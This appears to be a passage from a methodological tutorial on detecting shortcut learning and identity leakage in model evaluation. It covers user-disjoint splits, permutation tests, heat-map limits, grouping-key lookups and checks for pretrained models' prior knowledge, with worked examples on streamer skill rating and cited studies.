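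Changing one processing step at a time can identify the cue. WaveRep's final score flagged about a quarter of the real clips in DVF, which are stored in an older format, at a threshold set to flag 5% of the real clips in WaveRep's own benchmark. Re-encoding the DVF clips into the newer format, with no other change, lowered this to at most 6%, so the format was the cause. A version of ReStraV flagged 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark after re-encoding alone, but 72% when their frame rate was also reduced to eight frames per second.

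The same-label comparison applies directly to streams. If a model can tell expert streamers apart using only the overlay, the overlay contains information about who the streamer is beyond the label "expert". As in the naming test, the test clips should come from broadcasts not used for training. The comparison is less clear for the centre of the screen, because experts also differ in how they play.

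### When there is no single cue

Sometimes the search doesn't end in a short list of cues. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles, on which simple classifiers score about 0.99. The real articles all came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones came from other outlets.

Three leaks were easy to find. The subject field had different values for real and fake articles, so a classifier given only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. But removing the agency's name and the duplicates from the data lowered a text-only classifier's F1 by 1.2 points, from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

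Verma then deleted the words to which the classifier gave the most weight.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The signal was spread across the house style, in words such as "said", weekday names and "featured image". Training on 543 articles was enough to reach a score of 0.933. The classifiers did little better than chance on a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. Those statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the change of genre probably explains some of the failure. The loss was smaller on new topics within the original collection, where average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. A larger language model, DistilBERT, did better than the simple classifier on familiar topics but lost more than twice as much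 on new ones.

A streamer's surroundings may give them away through several weak cues, with room colour, brightness, overlay and compression each contributing a little. A team can check this by masking regions in order of importance and plotting the model's score. A sudden drop suggests that the model relies on one or two cues, while a slow decline means that deleting cues one by one is unlikely to solve the problem.

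### What heat maps can and can't find

A heat map colours each part of a picture by its estimated importance to the model's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method that works backwards through the network and divides the output f(x) among the pixels, so that the relevance R_p of all pixels adds up to it:

Σ R_p = f(x).

Their maps of horse pictures highlighted a source tag in the corner, which nobody had noticed in this widely used collection. They also grouped the maps by similarity and found a second shortcut that inspecting them one at a time had not revealed. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) likewise pools maps over a whole data set, and finds shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of the images.

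The horse finding holds up because the researchers cut and pasted the tag. The map alone would have been poor evidence, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience*. They trained groups of networks to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on either 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, half of each, or none. The first group learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal.

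All five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative or random in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter. A streamer's logo is bright and has sharp edges, so these methods would probably highlight it even for a model that relied only on the gameplay.

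Testing with a planted cue requires a comparison model trained with the same mark placed at random. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plants a white square on all training pictures of cars. Heat maps from two common methods then peak on the square in 96% and 100% of marked test pictures. Without the comparison model, it's unclear how much of this comes from the shortcut and how much from the square being conspicuous.

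Adebayo and colleagues made such a comparison with a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For hand X-rays with the tag, they scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but models that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. On images without the tag, the methods gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the model. They also did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

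The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, they did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. With a warning, they rejected them only when using a method that tests the influence of a concept named in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* replaces visual inspection with correlations computed across many heat maps, to look for cues that people can't see. A heat map can suggest which regions to mask or swap, but masking or swapping them is still necessary to test whether the model uses what is there.

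### Removing the cue and running both splits again

Once a team has found a cue, it can remove it from every video, retrain the model, and repeat both splits.

| Video-based score | User-disjoint score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls close to the user-disjoint score | Unchanged | The cue carried most of the identity effect |
| Hardly changes | Unchanged | Other cues identify the streamers just as well |
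| Falls | Falls | The edit also removed evidence of skill, or damaged the picture |
| Falls or stays the same | Rises | The model has learned more from the play |

The team should edit all the training videos, because models in Alavi's simulations kept using a shortcut when only half the training examples had been edited. The team should also check that the edits worked. When software generated edits from written instructions, only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had actually changed the background.

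Another approach leaves the videos unchanged and penalises the model for using identity. With one label per streamer, this has the same problem as removing identity from the features. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) finds that penalties work when the shortcut correlates only with known concepts, but fail when it correlates with unknown ones. One common penalty made the problem worse by putting all the weight on the shortcut. Skill is closer to the unknown case, because nobody has labelled the moments of good play.

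Removing identity from a network's features has not done much better. Cakiroglu and colleagues removed the directions that separated one benchmark's real clips from another's. The detectors' mean AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.804 for a standard method that matches the overall statistics of the two sets. The directions also differed for each pair of benchmarks, so directions that distinguish one group of streamers may be of little use for another.

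Alavi's work gives the best evidence on how often another cue takes over. In a simple model, each cue has a strength s, and the answer is right if

strength of the real evidence + strengths of the cues that point the right way − strengths of the cues that mislead > 0.

Suppose the play has strength 1, and the logo and face have strength 2 each. In a clip where the logo points to the wrong answer and the other two cues point to the right one, the sum is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the model answers correctly. Removing the face from all videos changes the sum to 1 − 2 = −1, so the model now gets this clip wrong, although it relies on the logo no more than before. Removing the logo as well brings the sum back to 1.

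The same thing happened with photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark predicted the species group. When Alavi made the background uninformative, accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When Alavi made the watermark uninformative instead, accuracy on pictures with a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the hardest group of pictures still rose with each removal, from 66.5% with neither cue removed to 98.2% with both removed.

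In the cat and dog pictures with eight shortcuts, Alavi removed four and tested the network on 15 groups of pictures in which one or more of the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 groups and rose in none, with an average loss of 42 points. These pictures were built to contain several shortcuts, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in real data. In the news articles, which are a natural example, the remaining cues made up for nearly everything Verma removed. A game stream shows a logo, a face, a room and an overlay at once, so it probably gives a model just as many substitute cues.

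## Shortcuts that a user-disjoint split does not reveal

A model can't use a fox logo unique to one streamer to classify that streamer's videos if the training data excludes them. Other cues are shared by many streamers. Suppose a hardware company sponsors 60% of expert streamers and 5% of novices, and every sponsored streamer shows its banner. A model that answers "expert" when it detects the banner and "novice" otherwise correctly classifies 60% of the experts and 95% of the novices. If the two groups are equally common, its accuracy is 77.5%, even on streamers it has never seen.

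The user-level permutation test doesn't reveal this shortcut either. After a shuffle, sponsored streamers are about as likely as anyone else to have the label "novice", so the banner hardly helps the model predict the label and the scores stay close to chance. A team could therefore find no identity confounding, report a good score on new users, and still have a model that ignores the gameplay.

Streams contain many cues that correlate with skill and appear across different users. Members of a professional team show the same logo. Tournament broadcasts share the organiser's overlay, and only strong players qualify. Successful streamers can afford better cameras. Popularity also tends to rise with skill, and in the 2019 Twitch study, the number of chat messages ranked unseen players better than any other single input. Benchmarks for AI-generated video have a similar gap because they hold out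 generators but not the collections that supply the real clips.

Unlike the fox logo, these cues may be linked to skill throughout the population, so a model that uses them can predict ranks fairly well on average. But a scout wants good players whom nobody has noticed yet, and the banner rule labels every unsponsored expert a novice. In this example, 40% of experts are unsponsored.

### New channels, familiar advertisers

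*ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to classify advertising in YouTube videos likely to reach children and teenagers. The data contain 3,360 videos from 939 channels. Each video has a sponsored passage that viewers marked through SponsorBlock, a browser extension for skipping such passages. The competing systems could use only text, which included the transcript of the passage, the video's title and description, the channel's name and a product web page linked from the description. They had to identify the type of offer, the kind of product and possible breaches of EU consumer law. The language model GPT-5.4 produced the labels after the organisers reviewed samples and revised its instructions.

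The organisers made the split user-disjoint by channel.

| | Training | Development (validation) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 2,353 | 504 | 503 |
| Channels | 632 | 154 | 153 |

But companies advertise on many channels. One competing team found that 54.5% of the advertisers in the test set also appear in the labelled data, and that these advertisers account for 70.4% of the test videos. Another team found that 65.0% of the test videos promote a web domain that also appears in training.

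The first team also tried a lookup that gives each video its advertiser's usual label in the training data. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally.

| Method | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | Test set | 0.0818 |
| The advertiser's usual label | Development set | 0.4649 |
| Best competition entry | Test set | 0.7347 |

The lookup might score differently on the test set, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a rule that uses only the advertiser's identity does far better than a constant answer.

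Bertaglia and colleagues argue that the split remains valid because they designed it to test systems on new channels. They accept that it can't measure how well a system handles an advertiser it has never seen. For a future edition, they suggest holding out some advertisers as well, or reporting separate results for familiar and new advertisers.

I think this defence is sound, since a regulator monitoring YouTube will keep seeing the same large advertisers. How much the overlap matters depends on the task. If a company sells only one kind of product, remembering the company is a reasonable way to identify the product. For legal risks, a system's prediction should be based on what the presenter says in the video. The advertiser is probably a weaker guide to these risks, because even near-identical training examples had the same full set of risk labels only 43% to 63% of the time.

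One overall score can hide a large difference between familiar and new advertisers. A system that labels 75% of the test videos correctly might do equally well on both groups, or it might be right about 90% of the videos from familiar advertisers and only 39% of those from new advertisers (0.704 × 0.90 + 0.296 × 0.39 ≈ 0.75).

Reporting the two groups separately would require a larger test set, because only about 149 of the 503 test videos come from new advertisers. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) found in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* that even the 504 development videos were too few to rank systems reliably. They split these videos into two halves that shared no channels and scored 300 candidate systems on each half. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.37 for the three tasks.

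Steigerwald and colleagues also measured how each input affects the score when all test channels are new. Adding the channel's name did not help, changing the average score by −0.006. The product page helped most, raising the score by 0.080 for the type of offer and 0.116 for the kind of product. The page describes what is on sale, but it also identifies the advertiser, and GPT-5.4 had used it to produce the labels for these two tasks. A test on new advertisers would show how much of the gain depends on recognising the advertiser.

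### When holding out users changes nothing

Sometimes the user is the wrong thing to hold out. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a network to identify what kind of service an encrypted internet connection is for, such as streaming or gaming. The network received the size, direction and timing of the data packets, but not the address of the client (the user's computer) or the server.

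They used two data sets. One has 201,600 connections in 18 categories, sampled from four weeks of traffic on a national research network. The other comes from 75 recordings of 15 apps on a 5G phone network, with one app per recording. The table gives macro-F1.

| What the split keeps together | Research network | Phone recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (connections split at random) | 0.781 | 0.992 |
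| Recording session (a day on the research network) | 0.780 | 0.567 |
| Client | 0.779 | not reported |
| Server | 0.588 | 0.637 |

On the research network, holding out clients made no difference to the score, but holding out servers lowered it by 0.192. One client uses many services, so recognising the client doesn't reveal the category, whereas a server's address is a strong clue to it. In the phone recordings, each recording shows only one app, so a model that recognises the recording can identify the app.

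The client result comes from eight runs per split. A third of the 48,072 clients appear on more than one day, so the split by day left many clients in both sets. Separating them still made no difference. The paper's limitations section lists the client test as future work, which is probably left over from an earlier draft.

As with LipNet, the lower scores don't prove that the network used a shortcut. The 0.567 score partly measures performance on new apps, because some apps have only one or two recordings. In one split, every connection from the game Roblox was in the test set, and the training set had only one other app from the same category.

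Sharma and colleagues recommend running a lookup on each identifier before training the main model, using a small decision tree that receives only that identifier. On the research network, the tree scored 0.772 from the server's address alone when servers could appear on both sides of the split, and 0.026 when they couldn't. In the phone recordings, it scored 0.983 from the recording's identifier alone on the random split, and 0 when whole recordings were held out. The score is bound to collapse because a lookup has no entry for values absent from training. The collapse confirms that the split works, and the high score on the random split is the warning sign of a shortcut.

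Their rule is to choose a split under which every lookup scores close to the majority-class baseline. On the research network, the server split they recommend doesn't fully meet this rule. A lookup on the server's name, from which the publishers had derived the labels, scored 0.967 on the other splits and still scored 0.791 on the server split, where the test addresses were new. Several addresses can share a name, so many names must have appeared in both the training and test data. A stricter test would also hold out server names.

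### Testing several grouping keys

For streams, the same approach has four steps:

1. Record the possible grouping keys for each video, such as streamer, team, sponsor, tournament, overlay template and month.
2. Run a lookup on each key under the user-disjoint split. For a test video with the value v, the lookup gives the most common label among *training users* with that value. If v is new, it gives the most common label overall.
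3. If a key's lookup clearly beats the majority-class baseline, hold out whole values of that key as well as whole users, retrain the model, and compare the scores.
4. Hold out all the suspicious keys together.

Counting users instead of videos in the second step prevents one prolific streamer from determining a sponsor's label. The fourth step is necessary because a model may recognise both the sponsor and the tournament and use one when the other is new, just as it can switch from a logo to a face. Sharma and colleagues held out only one key at a time, and note that each of their splits leaves other links in place.

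Some keys contain others. For example, if each player belongs to only one team, holding out whole teams also holds out their players. Tournaments are harder to separate because each has many players and most players enter several. Linking all videos that share a player or a tournament could put nearly the whole data set in one group.

A team can instead choose 20% of the players and 20% of the tournaments for testing. If the videos are spread evenly, 64% involve neither and can be used for training, 4% involve both a test player and a test tournament, and 32% involve only one of the two. In a data set the size of the cleaned Counter-Strike data, the 4% would be about 65 clips. The 32% can't be used for training, but they provide two more test sets. With a few clips held back from the 64%, one trained model gives four scores, as in this invented example where guessing scores 0.50:

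| | Tournament in training | New tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Streamer in training | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| New streamer | 0.74 | 0.56 |

An ordinary user-disjoint split would give an accuracy close to 0.74, because most of its test clips come from tournaments that also appear in the training data. Accuracy falls to 0.56 when both the streamer and the tournament are new, so most of the model's apparent ability to rate new streamers depended on knowing the tournament. As with new users, the team should rotate the held-out tournaments and keep the number of training videos constant.

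If all players in a team have the same label, researchers can also adapt the permutation test by shuffling the labels among teams instead of players and keeping the user-disjoint split. A score above chance then suggests that the model recognises teams.

Every streamer has some level of popularity, so researchers can't hold it out in this way, but they can match streamers on it. For example, they can compute AUC using only expert-novice pairs with similar follower counts. If the AUC falls from 0.75 over all pairs to 0.55 over matched pairs, most of the model's ranking ability came from popularity or something correlated with it. The same method works for camera quality, with resolution or bitrate as a rough measure.

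### Streamers the model already knows

A user-disjoint split covers only the researchers' own training data. Many video models are first pretrained on images and text from the web, then fine-tuned on the researchers' examples. If the web data included a famous streamer's photographs, interviews and tournament results, the model may recognise that streamer even if fine-tuning used none of their videos. It may even have learned the streamer's label, since leagues publish their rankings. The scouting tool of Yan and colleagues already uses a pretrained model.

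There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether such models recognise streamers or esports players. The closest evidence concerns other public figures and brands.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text. They showed each model a face and asked which of four other faces belonged to the same person. Qwen3VL-2B was right 77.1% of the time for celebrities it could name and 41.1% for invented faces. For the larger Qwen3VL-8B, the figures were 83.9% and 65.7%. Each model could name only 8 to 11 of the celebrities, so these results come from few people.

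Their experiment with paintings is closer to rating skill. The models chose which of four paintings had the same style as a fifth, and the right answer was always by the same painter. When Qwen3VL-8B reasoned in words, it scored 73.0% for painters it could name and 37.2% for others. A model that can name the painter can answer without comparing brushwork, just as a model that can name a player may be able to give the rank without following the play. Comparing the model's internal features directly, without asking for an answer in words, also worked better for the painters it could name (68.2% against 51.2%), so their styles may also be more distinctive. One smaller model, Gemma3-4B, did slightly worse on the painters it could name.

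Logos can also trigger a model's prior knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, showed four models logos that contain no text. The models reported text, often the brand's name, in 53% to 66% of cases, and still did so when the researchers blurred the logos or covered parts of them. The models also associated brands with qualities, such as Nike with athleticism. So a model might still recognise a blurred team logo and associate it with strong players.

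Models can sometimes answer questions about a video without access to it. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a model correctly answered a video benchmark question about the colour of Melania Trump's coat at a meeting in Helsinki from the question alone. The model answered incorrectly when it was given the video without the question.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could answer 779 four-choice questions about 61 films without seeing the films. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 answered 39% to 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed questions until the models scored about 25% without the film, which left 628 questions.

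*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) found no such effect for InternVL2 on two television series. Given only the name of the series and the question, the model scored 17.8% on one and 19.4% on the other, compared with 20% for guessing. Shahgir and colleagues found that a later model from the same family, InternVL3.5-14B, reliably named only two of 21 famous people. Prior knowledge varies between models, so these results may not hold for others, and researchers need to test the model they use.

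### Checking for prior knowledge

The simplest check is to give the model a streamer's name without any video and ask for the skill label. If its accuracy on the test streamers is higher than the majority-class baseline, it already has some information about them. Invented names serve as a control, because a model may predict skill from the style of a name. Researchers can also attach a famous professional's name to a novice's clip and see whether the rating rises.

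They can then show the model a picture of the streamer and ask who it is. Shahgir and colleagues used four pictures per person and counted the person as known if the model named them correctly at least once. A model that refuses to answer may still recognise the person. minimaxir (2025) compared six models and found that Gemini readily named public figures while ChatGPT and Claude behaved differently, and attributed this to how the companies had trained them. If a model refuses, asking it to match two pictures of the same streamer without giving a name may reveal more.

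Obscure streamers make a better test set than famous ones. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked image generators to draw 1,269 public figures by name and compared the results with real photographs. The likenesses tended to be closer for people whose Wikipedia pages had more views (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the generator). For the least famous tenth, a test for remembered faces could barely distinguish real names from invented ones. The study did not test models that judge video, but fame probably matters for them too. Since obscure streamers may also be weaker players with cheaper cameras, researchers should compare them with famous streamers of the same rank.

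Another option is to use streamers who started after the model's pretraining data ended. New recordings of an established streamer aren't enough, because the model may have learned to recognise the person from older ones. *The Model Hears You* (2025) describes a test of whether GPT-4o recognises people by voice that uses only recordings released after June 2024. This keeps the test recordings out of the training data, but earlier recordings of the same voices could still be in it. The protocol also excludes clips in which the model can identify the speaker from the transcript, which is useful for streamers who often say their channel's name.

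Researchers can also hide the streamer's identity and measure how far the score falls. *StoryVideoQA* (2026) ran a similar test on questions about well-known films, replacing the names of 147 characters and 147 places with labels such as "Character 1". The best system's score fell by 4.42% to 82.08%. The labels replaced names in the questions, answers, subtitles and list of characters, but the actors' faces were presumably still visible. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports that models link information about a person across text and images, so removing only part of it leaves other ways to identify that person. For streams, researchers should hide the name, face, voice and team logo together, and use control masks as before.

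### Another platform, season or game

Testing a model on another platform, a later season or a different game breaks many shortcuts at once, including some that nobody has thought to record. But each change also affects things other than the shortcuts.

| New test data | Cues that may disappear | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another platform | Overlays, compression and local sponsors | Who streams, and how the platform ranks players |
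| A later season | Old team logos, tournament graphics and sponsors | The game's rules and tactics, and players' skill |
| Another game | The original game's displays, teams and tournaments | What skilled play looks like, and how well the model knows the game |

A good score on data from another platform or a later season is strong evidence against shortcuts, though some cues carry over. A sponsor can appear on both Twitch and YouTube, and successful streamers may have better cameras on every platform. A later season also includes many of the same streamers, so the test still needs to be user-disjoint.

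A poor score is harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025) reports that models predicted viewers' engagement best for popular shooters with easy-to-read graphics. A skill model might therefore do badly on an obscure game just because its pretraining included little of that game.

The traffic study shows that the result of testing on later data can depend on the time covered. On the research network, training on earlier connections and testing on later ones made no difference, but the test period was only six days, too short to show gradual change. In the phone recordings, which span five months, the same kind of split lowered macro-F1 from 0.992 to 0.433. App versions and network conditions also changed during those months, so the drop has several possible causes.

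Sharma and colleagues also trained a network on one data set and tested it on the other, using the three categories the data sets share. It scored 0.246 in one direction and 0.286 in the other, no better than a trivial rule. When they gave it five labelled connections per category from the new data set, without retraining its feature extractor, the scores rose to 0.676 and 0.416. At least in the first direction, the features were still useful, and much of the failure came from how the network matched them to categories. The result comes from a single run.

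A team whose skill model fails on a new platform could try the same thing with a few labelled streamers from that platform, none of whom should be in the test set.
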